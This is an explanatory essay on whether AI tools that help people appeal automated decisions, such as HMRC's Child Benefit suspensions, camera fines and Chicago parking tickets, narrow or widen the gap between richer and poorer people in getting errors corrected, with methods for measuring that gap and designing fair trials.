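# Do AI appeal tools narrow or widen the wealth gap in contesting automated decisions?

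## Automated decisions, the steps of an appeal, and what each step costs

Computer systems issue parking and speeding fines, value homes for property tax, turn down insurance claims and flag people whose benefits a government then stops. Some of these decisions are wrong. The person affected can usually ask for a correction, but poorer people do so less often than richer people. The wealth gap in contestability is the difference between the two groups in how often wrong decisions against them get corrected. AI appeal tools use language models to explain a decision, advise whether to contest it or write the appeal. They have made part of the work of appealing nearly free, which might narrow the gap or widen it.

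In October 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, wrote to Simon Pilbrow, a Tesco supermarket employee who lives near London. It had stopped his Child Benefit, a weekly payment for people raising children, because it had no record of his return from a five-day family holiday in Vienna in 2023. He had flown home to Heathrow. To get the payments back, he was asked to complete a 12-page form and provide letters from his child's school, hospital records and three months of bank statements, according to *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, a report by the Belfast news site The Detail.

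HMRC had found him by matching its claimants against Home Office data on air passengers. It suspended 23,794 claims this way, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. By April 2026 HMRC had confirmed 59% of them, about 14,000 claims, as eligible and 38% as fraudulent or incorrect. The data were known to include people who had booked a flight and then cancelled, and to miss the return of anyone who flew out and came home by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border.

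### Automated decisions, contestability and appeals

An automated decision is one that a computer system wholly or largely makes about a person. Agencies often dispute the label. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making here, because its staff suspended the payments and weighed the evidence. But in practice the suspensions were largely automated. The names came from the match, and HMRC had moved the payroll check, which would have caught many false matches, from the start of the process to the end. It was relying on temporary staff, who lacked the experience to do the check at the start.

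Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the 'core feature' of AI solutions* (2026) noted that bus cameras in New York led to more than 870 tickets for legally parked vehicles, and that similar errors followed in Alameda, California. Both transit agencies claimed that staff reviewed the cases. NBC New York traced one man's ten or so tickets to cameras that had not been programmed to recognise the legal parking zones along a bus lane. If reviewers approve nearly everything the cameras flag, the decision is still effectively automated.

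Contestability is how far a person can in practice challenge a decision and get it corrected. An appeal is a request to review and change a decision, made either to the body that decided (internal review) or to a separate one such as a tribunal, an ombudsman or a court (external review). Some computer scientists write instead about "recourse", meaning changes a person could make to get a better answer from the system, such as paying off a card before applying again for a loan. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, point out that recourse in this sense assumes the decision was correct. It would not have helped Pilbrow, who needed HMRC to correct a mistake.

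### The steps, from the notice to the correction

Lyons and colleagues derived the steps of an appeal from 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework. A person has to know that there is a decision and a way to contest it, needs some explanation to judge whether to try, and needs a way to get a review. The review leads to a new decision, which may start the process again. For the person appealing, this involves smaller steps: noticing the decision, understanding it, deciding to contest it, getting records, writing and filing the appeal, attending a hearing, waiting, and winning.

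People can miss a decision even when a letter tells them about it. The Independent reported that Cerys, a mother of three in Liverpool, lost her Child Benefit after a trip to Amsterdam of less than 24 hours and at first thought HMRC's letter was a scam. Others know the outcome but not that software produced it. Kevin De Liban, founder of the US advocacy group TechTonic Justice, argues in *AI Means ‘Oh No’ for Low-Income Americans* that people can hardly prove a system wrong if they don't know it is in use.

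The next step is to understand the decision. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes Maria, a Belfast mother who flew to Italy and came back through Dublin. HMRC wrote to her with the date she left, her destination and the sentence "we have no record of your return". That explanation is fairly clear, but to see the error in it, she had to know that the UK does not check passports on the Irish land border, so the Home Office had no record of her crossing.

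People decide whether to appeal partly on their chances of winning, which they can misjudge. *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024), a study of US health insurers' refusals to pay for care that surveyed 1,340 adults, found that patients who underestimated how often appeals succeed were less likely to appeal their own denials. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 245 of whom chose not to appeal; some did not know how, and some thought nobody would answer. Queries do sometimes go unanswered. Rose Burke, a Brooklyn driver, told CBS News that she tried to query months of warnings about a spot where she had parked legally, got no response, and then received a $50 ticket (*Brooklyn Drivers Say They're Being Unfairly Ticketed For Parking In Bus Lanes*).

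Getting records was the most burdensome step in the Child Benefit cases. One London family spent a whole day printing bank statements and arranging other papers, and doubted that their overworked doctor's surgery would ever write the letter HMRC wanted. James Willis, an engineer in Devon, had to produce medical records for a two-year-old who had not been ill since January, The Detail reported. HMRC already had much of the proof. When it went back to its payroll data in late October, it automatically reinstated 5,327 payments, more than a fifth of the total. This did not help the self-employed, whom the payroll system does not cover, or presumably parents out of work.

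Claimants had one month to reply to HMRC's letter. The letter was 14 pages long, with more than 70 questions, for people who had travelled to most European countries, and six pages for people who had travelled elsewhere. HMRC had not tested the longer version. If a parent did not reply, HMRC ended the benefit. A parent who replied and lost could ask for a formal reconsideration and then appeal. In its 2024 pilot, HMRC also invited claimants to telephone interviews, somewhat like hearings, but few attended and it dropped the interviews. The National Audit Office does not explain the low attendance. Some of the invited claimants had left the country, and others may have had trouble with the call.

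Waiting costs claimants money when an agency stops payments before making enquiries. HMRC told Willis that reinstatement could take up to ten weeks from the day it received his documents. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children gets £44.95 a week, so a ten-week delay holds back about £450. Cheaper drafting does little to shorten the wait. In the case covered by TechRadar's *‘I did it all with the help of AI’*, a driver fought a parking ticket with ChatGPT's help and won, but only after three years.

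Winning an appeal may not make up for everything the person lost. HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but by April 2026 it had paid compensation to only 51 claimants, totalling £3,200.

### Learning, compliance and psychological costs

Scholars of administrative burden, the load a procedure places on the person using it, sort these demands into three kinds. The scheme comes from the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what happened, what the rules are and what one can do about it. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees, travel and hours. Psychological costs are the stress, the stigma and the feeling of being accused.

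| Step | What it takes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Opening the notice, trusting it, spotting the deadline | Learning |
| Understanding | Working out what the system got wrong and which rule applies | Learning |
| Deciding to contest | Judging the odds, and facing an official dispute | Learning, psychological |
| Getting records | Collecting bank, school, medical or official papers | Compliance |
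| Writing and filing | Completing the form or letter in time | Compliance |
| Attending a hearing | Taking time off, travelling, speaking up | Compliance, psychological |
| Waiting | Going without the money, chasing replies | Psychological, plus lost income |
| Winning | Checking that the correction and any refund arrive | Compliance |

Before the rollout, HMRC had judged that eligible parents would face a "small additional administrational burden". It counted the form but overlooked the work of finding evidence and the anger at being asked for it. Pilbrow was "absolutely raging at having to prove that I live in my own country", and Willis had to dig out boarding passes from his trip to a sister's funeral. An agency can also shift these burdens. Since March 2026, HMRC has given parents a month to prove eligibility before it suspends payments, which removes most of the financial harm of waiting,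 and it now accepts documents online.

### Why AI might narrow the gap, and why it might widen it

The prediction that AI appeal tools narrow the wealth gap starts from fixed costs, which stay the same whatever the size of the claim. A lawyer's fee or a lost day's work is a fixed cost, and it weighs most on people with little money and small sums in dispute. Suppose two people each have an even chance of overturning a wrong decision, one with £400 at stake and the other with £4,000, and help with the appeal costs £300. The larger appeal brings in £2,000 on average, well above the cost of help, but the smaller one brings in only £200. If software does the helper's job for free, the £400 appeal becomes worth filing, while the £4,000 appeal would have gone ahead anyway. To the extent that poorer people have smaller sums at stake, they file most of the new appeals. The effect is stronger still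 when richer and poorer people have the same sum at stake, because a £300 fee can be a month's food for a poorer household.

The widening prediction is that AI helps people more if they already have skill, time and confidence, because they hear of the tool sooner, ask it better questions and catch the mistakes in its draft. The same arithmetic can give this result too. If drafting becomes free for two people with the same £400 dispute, each still has to deal with the records, the hearing and the wait. That might cost the equivalent of £100 for a salaried worker with paid leave and online banking, and £250 for a worker who would lose two shifts and borrow to cover the delay. With £200 to gain on average, the salaried worker now files and the shift worker still doesn't. Neither would have filed when both also had to pay £300 for help, so free drafting has created a gap between them.

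The disagreement is about whether the price of advice and drafting stops poorer people from appealing, or whether other obstacles do. *Rationing by Inconvenience* partly supports both sides. It found that less affluent people were significantly less likely to appeal denials, and it attributes many unfiled appeals to administrative burdens, including learning costs. Software seems able to reduce these burdens, since a tool can quickly correct a patient who underestimates the odds of winning. But psychological costs also kept people from appealing, and Black patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were less likely to win the appeals they did pursue, as were people in worse health. Getting more people to file would not remove those differences in success. Because the study surveyed past behaviour, it cannot show how people would act with an AI tool, so the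 experiment with an AI assistant for property tax appeals in Dallas County, Texas, is especially important to this dispute.

### Do burdens screen out weak claims?

Some people think an appeal should take at least some effort. Economists have argued, at least since a 1982 paper by Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser, that a nuisance can be useful because the people willing to put up with it tend to have the most to gain. On this view, a parent who has moved abroad has little reason to answer 70 questions, a parent who lives in Leeds will answer them, and officials spend their time on cases that deserve it. HMRC made a related argument when it preferred its enquiries to periodically asking all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility. About 9,000 of the suspended claims did turn out to be ineligible.

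Critics of the argument agree that burdens deter people but question whether they deter the right ones. Screening by burden works only if the burden is easier to bear for people with good claims than for people with bad ones. How hard it is to get a doctor's letter or spend a day printing documents depends on the surgery's fee, the claimant's job and their access to a printer. Such burdens sort people by resources instead of merit, so a richer claimant with a weaker case may well get through.

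HMRC's results show how hard it is to tell the two kinds of sorting apart. In the pilot, where parents had to document their residence, 54% of the matches HMRC investigated were classed as ineligible. In the 2025 rollout, after HMRC began accepting confirmation by telephone without papers, 38% were. HMRC attributes the difference to the telephone route. The National Audit Office thinks this route probably lowered the standard of proof, so some ineligible parents may have regained their payments. But HMRC ended the payments of anyone who did not respond, so the pilot's "ineligible" group probably included eligible parents who gave up on the paperwork. An easier procedure would have let those parents keep their payments. The rollout also used five years of travel data and the pilot only twelve months, so the comparison cannot settle which explanation is right.

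### An explanation needs a procedure behind it

AI tools are good at explaining things, but Lyons and colleagues hold that contesting an algorithmic decision takes more than an explanation. It also requires a way to bring a challenge and a process for reviewing it. Most of the submissions they read agreed that explanations matter, but none described in any detail how people should be able to bring a challenge.

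People can lack either the information to dispute a decision or a workable way to appeal it. In Houston, Texas, a school district ended teachers' contracts based on scores from a private company's software, and the company kept its method secret. The teachers could go to court but had too little information to dispute the scores, and they won on that point, as Lyons and colleagues recount in their paper on administrative law. Laws that entitle people to reasons are aimed at this kind of failure. The social media users in Myers West's survey had trouble with the appeal itself. Most platforms offered one, but many users who tried it got no instructions, no reply or no contact with a person. Maria's problem with HMRC was also procedural. She knew what HMRC believed and why, but she still had a 12-page form to complete. Two changes to the procedure, the payroll check and the telephone line, restored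 most families' payments, and by mid-November 2025 HMRC had finished with 76% of the claims it confirmed as eligible.

An appeal procedure that works for individuals can still miss a fault in the system as a whole, and Lyons and colleagues suggest outside audits to find such faults. Sometimes a single appeal exposes one. In September 2025 a driver's challenge to a speeding offence on the M5 motorway led National Highways, which runs England's main roads, to report an anomaly to the government, according to Highways Magazine. Some cameras lagged slightly behind the electronic signs that change the speed limit, a delay that a driver could hardly detect. The fault was national and had caused about 2,650 false activations since 2021. Jervis (2026) reported in *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* that the Home Office revoked its approval of one camera model in November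 2026 and that 154 cameras went out of use.

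## How to measure whether the gap narrows

Measuring the wealth gap starts with a count of wrong decisions, such as the 2,650 or so false activations of England's lagging speed cameras. For any one income group, the number that get put right is a product:

errors corrected = wrong decisions × share who notice × take-up rate × overturn rate

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions against a group. If 80% of the people notice, 25% of those appeal and half of the appeals succeed, the agency corrects 100 errors and the other 900 stand. Because these rates multiply, a fall in one can cancel a rise in another. An AI tool that doubled the share who appeal to 50% would bring in 200 more appeals, but if only 25% of appeals then succeeded, the agency would still correct only 100 errors.

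Published figures rarely fit these terms exactly. An official take-up rate often covers everyone with a right to appeal, including the people who never noticed, so multiplying it by the share who notice would count them twice. A published overturn rate covers all appeals, including hopeless ones against correct decisions, so it is probably lower than the rate the formula uses, which is the chance that an appeal against a wrong decision succeeds.

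The correction rate is the number of errors corrected divided by the number of wrong decisions, 10% in this case, and the wealth gap is one group's rate minus the other's. The number of wrong decisions also matters. If a system makes more mistakes about one group, that group is left with more uncorrected errors even when both groups have the same correction rate. This happens with property tax in the United States, where *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2021) documents that Black and Hispanic residents bear a 10–13% higher tax burden for the same public services.

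The next step is to turn corrections into money:

net gain = (errors corrected × money at stake) − (appeals filed × cost of an appeal)

People pay the cost of every appeal they file, including the ones they lose. The money at stake is what a win saves, which can be less than the cut in a home's value suggests. In Texas, the taxed value of a person's main home can rise by at most 10% a year. A home might be taxed on $200,000 one year and valued by the county at $260,000 the next. If the owner appeals and gets the value cut to $230,000, the county records a success. But the owner saves nothing that year, because the cap already limited the taxed value to $220,000.

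The amount people expect to save also affects whether they appeal. Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025), in *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?*, gave randomly chosen homeowners in Dallas County, Texas, accurate figures on what similar households had saved by appealing. Each extra $100 that people expected to save raised their chance of filing by 1.3 percentage points. So poorer people file less partly because they have less to win and partly because appealing is harder for them, and filing rates alone cannot separate the two causes.

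### An invented example

In this invented example, 8% of a poorer group and 49% of a richer group file appeals, matching the 2021 rates in Dallas County for ordinary homes and for the richest 1%. An AI appeal tool raises the first rate by 6 percentage points and the second by 9.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer group's filing rate | 8% | 14% | |
| Richer group's filing rate | 49% | 58% | |
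| Ratio of filing rates, richer to poorer | 6.1 | 4.1 | Narrows |
| Difference in filing rates | 41 points | 44 points | Widens |
| Ratio of people who do not file, poorer to richer | 1.8 | 2.05 | Widens |

All of these figures are correct. The ratio of filing rates falls because 6 points is a 75% increase on 8%, while 9 points is only an 18% increase on 49%. In *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to measuring inequality in the health care of mothers and children, Barros and Victora (2013) fix the richer group's final rate and ask how far the poorer group has to rise to keep the gap from widening. With the richer group at 58%, the poorer group needs to reach only 9.5% to keep the ratio of filing rates at 6.1. It needs 17% to keep the difference at 41 points, and about 24% to keep the ratio of non-filers at 1.8. It reaches 14%, so the gap narrows only when measured by the ratio of filing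 rates.

Barros and Victora report this pattern in real data from Nepal, where the ratio between richer and poorer women in the use of skilled birth attendants fell between 1996 and 2006 while the difference grew. If an appeal tool produced the same pattern, the company selling it could truthfully cite the ratio to show that the gap had narrowed, while a critic could cite the difference to show that it had widened.

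The gains in money are more unequal than the gains in appeals. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, half of all appeals succeed, and $300 is at stake for each poorer person and $1,500 for each richer one. The tool brings 60 more appeals from the poorer group, which wins 30 of them, worth $9,000. It brings 90 more from the richer group, which wins 45, worth $67,500. If each appeal costs $50 in time and effort, the net gains are $6,000 and $63,000. If each costs $150, the poorer group gains nothing and the richer group gains $54,000.

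### Which measure answers which question

The difference in correction rates comes closest to measuring whether the gap narrows. It is how many more errors per 100 are corrected for richer people than for poorer people. Barros and Victora treat differences as a guide to the effort needed to close a gap, and ratios as a guide to how unfair it is.

The ratio of filing rates shows how many times as likely a richer person is to appeal as a poorer one. It is a poor guide to progress when few people appeal, because small changes move it a lot. If the poorer group's filing rate rises from 1% to 2%, for example, the ratio halves. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality*, an analysis of 92 countries, found the same sensitivity to small numbers in the figures for children with no vaccinations. When most people appeal, the ratio hardly changes,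 because it cannot exceed about 1.1 once 90% of the poorer group files.

Counting the people who do not file shows who is left behind. If the two groups are the same size, poorer people make up 64% of non-filers without the tool and 67% with it. *Chapter 20. Pairwise summary measures of health inequality*, part of the World Health Organization (WHO) guidance on measuring inequality, gives a similar example. In an imaginary country, 75% of urban children and 15% of rural children have had a vaccine, a ratio of 5.0. Conversely, 85% of rural children and 25% of urban children have not had it, a ratio of 3.4. The difference is 60 percentage points either way, which is a practical reason to prefer it to the ratio.

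Measuring the money gained shows who benefits, but the comparison can change depending on whether gains are counted in dollars or as a share of income. In the invented example, the tool gains the poorer group $9 per person and the richer group $67.50. If their incomes were $30,000 and $300,000, the poorer group would gain slightly more as a share of income.

People's values affect which measure they choose. In the example, both groups end up with more corrections. Someone who cares mostly about how poorer people fare could welcome the tool, but someone who cares about equality could object to it. A gap can also narrow because richer people do worse. WHO's *Chapter 22. Interpreting summary measures of health inequality* recommends reporting both a difference and a ratio, and looking at each group's figures. Readers can't judge the tool from a study that gives only one number for the gap.

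### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to count filings instead of corrections. The invented example has this flaw because it gives both groups the same 50% win rate, and in practice the rates may differ. Avenancio-León and Howard found that both the decision to appeal a property tax assessment and the outcome of the appeal vary by race. More filings may also not lead to more corrections, for instance if an appeal board can hold only a fixed number of hearings. A headline about letters written or appeals filed, with no overturn rate for each group, is a sign of this mistake.

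Another mistake is to study only people who signed up. Holz and colleagues mailed 100,615 households, and 3.9% responded. Of the respondents who received none of the figures, 45.5% filed an appeal themselves, compared with 8% of owners of ordinary homes a year earlier. The comparison is rough, because the volunteers' homes were worth more on average and everyone who took part got filing instructions. But the researchers acknowledge that their sample has too many people who were already inclined to appeal, and a control group that files far more often than the general public is a sign of this problem. Such a trial provides little evidence about people who throw the letter away, who may be the people it is most important for a tool to reach.

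Comparing people who chose to use a tool with people who did not is even worse. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) reviewed dozens of studies that compared people with and without lawyers in civil cases and judged almost all of them untrustworthy. Determined people are more likely to look for a lawyer, and lawyers may prefer cases they can win. An AI tool does not turn clients away, but determined people are still more likely to use it.

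Some studies treat every denial as wrong, either by dividing reversals by all denials or by counting every unappealed denial as lost care. The inspector general of the US health department instead had experts review a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone had appealed. The denials came from Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the public health insurance for older and disabled Americans. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* estimated that 13% of the refused prior authorizations, meaning approvals needed before treatment, met the coverage rules, as did 18% of the refused payments. If an insurer refuses 1,000 prior authorizations, 130 of them wrongly, and patients get 50 of those 130 reversed, dividing by all denials gives a correction rate of 5%, but the share of wrong denials reversed is 38%. If the share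 of denials that are wrong differs between richer and poorer patients, dividing by all denials also distorts the comparison between the two groups.

Studies that record wins and losses but not dates miss the harm caused by delay. Greiner and Pattanayak ran a trial with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run service that represented people appealing over unemployment benefits in Massachusetts. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, summarises the trial in *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*. The researchers randomly offered free representation in 78 of 207 cases. The offer had no detectable effect on the chance of winning, but cases with an offer took 53 days and the others 37. The state had wrongly refused benefits to about a third of the Bureau's clients, who would eventually win, so the delay probably hurt people who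 were owed money.

The last mistake is to confuse the share of people who appeal with the share of decisions that are appealed. Imagine 100 poorer drivers with one parking ticket each, ten of whom appeal. Among 100 richer drivers, 90 have one ticket and ten have six, and only those ten appeal, contesting every ticket. In both groups 10% of drivers appeal, but the richer group contests 40% of its tickets and the poorer group 10%. Both figures are correct, but a study that switches between them can invent a gap or hide one. The sign of this mistake is a count of appeals without a count of the people who filed them. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which looked for signs of AI drafting in lawsuits that people filed in US federal courts without a lawyer, did check for repeat filers and found that the flagged complaints came disproportionately from plaintiffs who were new to its data.

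### Substitutes for wealth

Wealth is what a household owns minus what it owes. Few agencies record it, so researchers usually sort people by something else.

Income is the closest common substitute for wealth, but it misses savings and debt. A retired couple with a paid-off house may have a low income but enough to live on during a long appeal, while a well-paid worker with large debts may not have enough. People also misreport their income, and casual workers' earnings change from month to month.

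Home value is an easy measure of wealth to get in the United States, where property tax records are public, but it leaves out the mortgage and the household's other assets, and it isn't available for renters. In property tax appeals, owners of more expensive homes also usually save more if they win, so a gap in filing by home value reflects both owners' resources and how much they stand to save.

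Researchers can score people by neighbourhood using only their addresses, but everyone in a neighbourhood then gets the same score. Avenancio-León and Howard found that just over half of the racial inequality in property tax burdens arose between neighbourhoods. The rest arose within them, and neighbourhood averages would have missed it.

Education is easy to ask about and rarely changes in adulthood. But it helps people write an appeal whether or not they have money, so a tool could close the gap between graduates and others without helping poor graduates at all. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reported that an AI assistant closed 75% of the gap in task scores between people with more and less education. Even so, 21% of the more educated assistant users reached the top score band, compared with 13% of the less educated. This is good evidence that AI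 can even out drafting skill, but weaker evidence about whether someone who would have to miss two shifts for a hearing decides to appeal.

Court studies can use fee waivers as a sign of low income, because US federal courts grant them to people who cannot afford the filing fee. *The New Pro Se* found waivers in 27.3% of complaints with signs of AI drafting and 24.4% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Waivers cover only people who sued and asked for one, so they cannot show how many poor people never went to court.

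For surveys in low- and middle-income countries, Barros and Victora favour an asset index, which combines a household's possessions and housing quality into one score. The score only ranks people against each other, and a different list of possessions can change the ranking. For appeals, a few questions about savings and debts would probably be more useful, because people rely on savings during a long wait.

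### The minimum design of a fair test

A fair test needs random assignment. An agency could put a link to the tool in a random half of its notices, so that the two groups differ only by chance. Researchers should then compare everyone who got the link, including people who never opened it, with everyone who did not. This measures the effect of offering the tool, which is what an agency controls. The effect on people who use it is larger. In the Massachusetts trial, 90% of people offered a representative had one at their hearing, but so did about 39% of the others, who found one elsewhere. The offer therefore changed representation for only about half of the people who received it. If it caused delay only through representation, its average delay of 16 days comes to roughly a month for each person whose representation it changed.

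Researchers should define the wealth groups before they see any results, because the cut-offs change the answer. In Nigeria in 2008, the richest tenth of women were 10.4 times as likely as the poorest tenth to have a skilled birth attendant, but the ratio between the richest and poorest fifths was 8.8. Researchers who chose the groups afterwards could pick whichever ratio suited them. The registration of the Dallas County trial of an AI chatbot (Holz 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior*) specifies a comparison between higher- and lower-income households in advance, but it sets no income cut-off and leaves blank the size of effect the trial could detect.

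Sample size is the hardest requirement. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Estimating a tool's average effect uses the whole sample, but estimating whether the effect differs between rich and poor means subtracting one group's effect from the other's, each estimated from half the sample. This doubles the standard error, the usual measure of how far an estimate may be off by chance. If the difference between the groups is half the size of the average effect, the trial needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect it. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting that difference, and when it did, the estimate would on average be more than three times too large. If the tool is so uneven that all of the benefit goes to one group, the same sample is enough to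 detect both the average effect and the difference.

In the invented example, the tool adds 7.5 points on average, and its effects on richer and poorer people differ by 3 points. By Gelman's method, a trial needs about 960 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, and about 24,000 to have the same chance of detecting the difference. At a 3.9% response rate, recruiting 24,000 volunteers would take about 615,000 letters, more than the 430,175 owner-occupied homes that Holz and colleagues counted in Dallas County. A small trial that finds no significant difference between richer and poorer people therefore usually provides very little evidence about the gap.

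An agency can test the tool through its own notices without recruiting volunteers. But fewer people would then use it, and if that halved both effects, the trial would need four times as many people. Even with the full effects, HMRC's 23,794 suspended Child Benefit claims would barely have been enough.

Outcomes should come from official records, because people who won may be more willing to answer a survey than people who gave up. The records should show whether the decision changed, by how much and when. The Dallas trial's registration lists filing as the main outcome and success as a secondary one, so the main result cannot show whether the chatbot got more errors corrected. Follow-up should last until the money arrives. Greiner and Pattanayak had decision dates but not payment dates, so they had to assume that a later decision meant a later cheque.

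## Deciding whether to contest a fine

Correction rates are usually hard to calculate because nobody checks the decisions that people don't contest, so the number of wrong decisions is unknown. Chicago's parking tickets are an exception. Many of the city's parking rules apply only on certain streets, at certain hours or after heavy snow, and the city keeps records of all three, so an outsider can check whether a rule was in force when a ticket was written. In *475,106 Mistakes*, Henricks, Poulos and colleagues (2022) checked about 3.6 million tickets from August 2012 to May 2018 this way and classed 13.2% of them as wrong. Drivers contested only 7% of the wrong tickets.

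### How the researchers found the wrong tickets

They picked seven kinds of violation that depend on place, time or weather. For each ticket, they checked whether the car was inside the restricted zone, whether the officer wrote the ticket during restricted hours and, for snow rules, whether enough snow had fallen. Street cleaning tickets made up 313,983 of the errors, about two-thirds. Chicago sweeps each part of the city on set dates between April and November, and officers wrote these tickets outside the months, days or hours when sweepers were due. Another 101,286 erroneous tickets went to cars parked without a resident's permit on streets outside any permit zone.

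Henricks and colleagues gave the city some leeway. For most rules they accepted tickets written up to a block from the restriction, and for the main snow rule they allowed three extra days after a snowfall of two inches or more. So they probably missed some wrong tickets, but they may also have counted some valid ones. If an officer mistyped the address or the time, a deserved ticket looks wrong, and some recorded addresses would put the car in Lake Michigan. The count also includes 38,292 expired-meter tickets that officers wrote outside downtown at the downtown rate of $65 instead of $50. Some of those drivers had probably let the meter run out, and the city overcharged them by $15. The 13.2% is therefore the share of tickets that the city's own records contradict, which is not quite the share written to drivers who had parked legally.

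People wrote all of these Chicago parking tickets. Based on the study's totals, about 18% of police tickets were wrong, compared with 12% of those from parking staff. IBM software then handled the records, notices and collections, and it did not block snow-route tickets written on days without snow.

Camera fines are closer to automated decisions. A camera records the car, a contractor reviews the images and the city mails a ticket to the owner, according to the US investigative newsroom ProPublica. A parked driver usually finds the ticket on the windscreen, but a driver caught by a camera may not know about the alleged offence until the ticket arrives in the mail, too late to photograph the street as it was that day.

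### Paying a wrong ticket, or doing nothing

Drivers contested 7% of the wrong parking tickets, and 22% of the wrong tickets drew late penalties. At least about 70% therefore drew neither, and drivers presumably paid most of those on time. So the typical response to a wrong ticket was to pay it, though a smaller number of drivers did nothing and then owed more.

Wrong tickets did not fall mainly on poorer areas. Four of the five areas with the most wrong tickets were at least 60% white, including the busy Near North Side, which had 37,918. But the twenty areas where wrong tickets most often drew a late penalty were all majority Black. In West Garfield Park, South Shore and Austin, 43–45% of wrong tickets drew one, about double the city's rate. Henricks and colleagues also linked 2,313 wrong tickets to bankruptcies. They think these drivers were probably heading for bankruptcy already, so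 the tickets may have made their situation worse without causing the bankruptcies.

Contest rates were lowest in Latino areas. In Gage Park, where 92% of residents are Latino, drivers contested 3% of wrong tickets, and the rate was 3–4% in six other areas where more than three-quarters of residents are Latino. The researchers suspect that fear of immigration enforcement is one reason, since the areas with the most undocumented residents were among those with the lowest rates. But they did not ask drivers why they had paid.

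These figures group neighbourhoods by ethnicity, not income. They are also based on where the car was parked, and the driver may live elsewhere. A wealthy visitor who pays a wrong ticket in Gage Park lowers the area's contest rate as much as a resident who does the same. The study is good evidence that people don't contest most wrong tickets, but weaker evidence that poorer drivers contest less than richer ones.

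### Who pays late on camera fines

The best Chicago evidence on differences by income concerns late fees. Sutton and Tilahun (2022), in *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, analysed 2.7 million camera tickets that Chicago residents received from 2016 to 2019. Low-income residents incurred late fees on 46% of their tickets and upper-income residents on 17%. The records do not include owners' incomes, so the comparison uses census data about the neighbourhoods where owners live, based on the addresses where they registered their cars.

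Households in majority Black neighbourhoods also got the most camera tickets, followed by those in majority Latino ones, although neither had significantly more cameras nearby. Road design seems to be part of the reason. ProPublica compared two speed cameras on roads with the same 30 mph limit. In 2020 the one on a wide four-lane road in mostly Black West Pullman issued 22,389 tickets for going at least 11 mph over the limit. The other, beside a park on a two-lane street with a pedestrian island in a whiter, richer area, issued five. Most of the drivers ticketed in West Pullman were probably speeding, so an appeal would not help them. However, cameras may treat drivers more evenly than police do. In *Study*, an item for the planning site Planetizen, Diana Ionescu (2024) reported on research finding that the drivers ticketed by Chicago's speed cameras matched an area's racial makeup more closely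 than those ticketed by police officers did.

The cameras make roads safer. Sutton and Tilahun compared crashes near 101 speed cameras in 2015–2017 with the number expected without cameras. There were 36 fewer fatal and severe-injury crashes, a 15% reduction, and 12% fewer injury and fatal crashes overall. Roughly 70% of the sites improved. But the number of tickets a camera issued had little relationship with its effect on safety, so cancelling wrong tickets or lowering late fees would not necessarily lead to more deaths.

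### What a wrong $60 ticket costs

In the period Henricks and colleagues studied, a Chicago driver had 14 days to contest a ticket by mail or 21 days to request an in-person hearing. The City of Chicago's *Consolidated Notice* now gives drivers 21 days from a mailed notice to contest by correspondence, at a virtual hearing or in person. If a driver misses that deadline, the city finds them liable by default. According to the City of Chicago's *Contest Tickets by Mail*, the driver then has another 21 days to ask the city to set the finding aside, but must do so in person. After that, the driver loses the right to contest, and the city adds a late penalty equal to the fine, up to a combined limit of $250. Collection costs can add another 22%, so a $60 ticket can become $120 and then about $146.

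To see what contesting costs, suppose the $60 ticket is wrong and the driver earns $18.64 an hour, the median for Black Chicagoans without a bachelor's degree in the figures Henricks and colleagues used. Suppose also that gathering photographs and writing a letter takes two hours, or half an hour with an AI tool, that a hearing in person costs a day's pay, and that a driver who loses pays the fine on time.

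| What the driver does | Cost if the ticket is cancelled | Cost if it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Pays at once | – | $60 |
| Contests by letter | $37 | $97 |
| Contests by letter with an AI tool | $9 | $69 |
| Contests in person | $149 | $209 |
| Loses by letter, then goes to court | $404 | $464 |
| Does nothing | – | $146 |

Unless the driver has more than a 62% chance of winning, paying the fine is cheaper than contesting it by letter. The AI tool lowers that threshold to about 16%. A hearing in person costs more than the fine even if the driver is certain to win.

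Going to court makes even less financial sense. Henricks and colleagues describe Mia Wills, a hospital worker who got a $100 ticket in June 2019 for parking in a school zone four days after the school year ended. She photographed the sign, which limited the ban to school days, and wrote a statement, but the hearing officer ruled against her. A further appeal would have cost $367. The city moved to dismiss the ticket only after a local TV station took up her case.

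That further appeal is a civil lawsuit, which the driver has to file within 35 days, according to the City of Chicago's *Appealing a Decision*. The form for people without a lawyer, the Clerk of the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Pro Se Complaint for Illinois Administrative Review* (2024), is only two pages long, but the $367 fee is the obstacle. Under the city's formula, a ticket with its late penalty cannot exceed $250, or $305 with collection costs. Unless the court waives or refunds the fee, a driver who pays it to fight one ticket loses money even if they win.

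Going by the table, drivers who would otherwise do nothing, usually because they have no cash to spare, stand to save $146 rather than $60. With an AI tool, contesting by letter is worthwhile for them even at a 6% chance of winning. A free tool is therefore worth most, per wrong ticket, to the drivers least able to pay.

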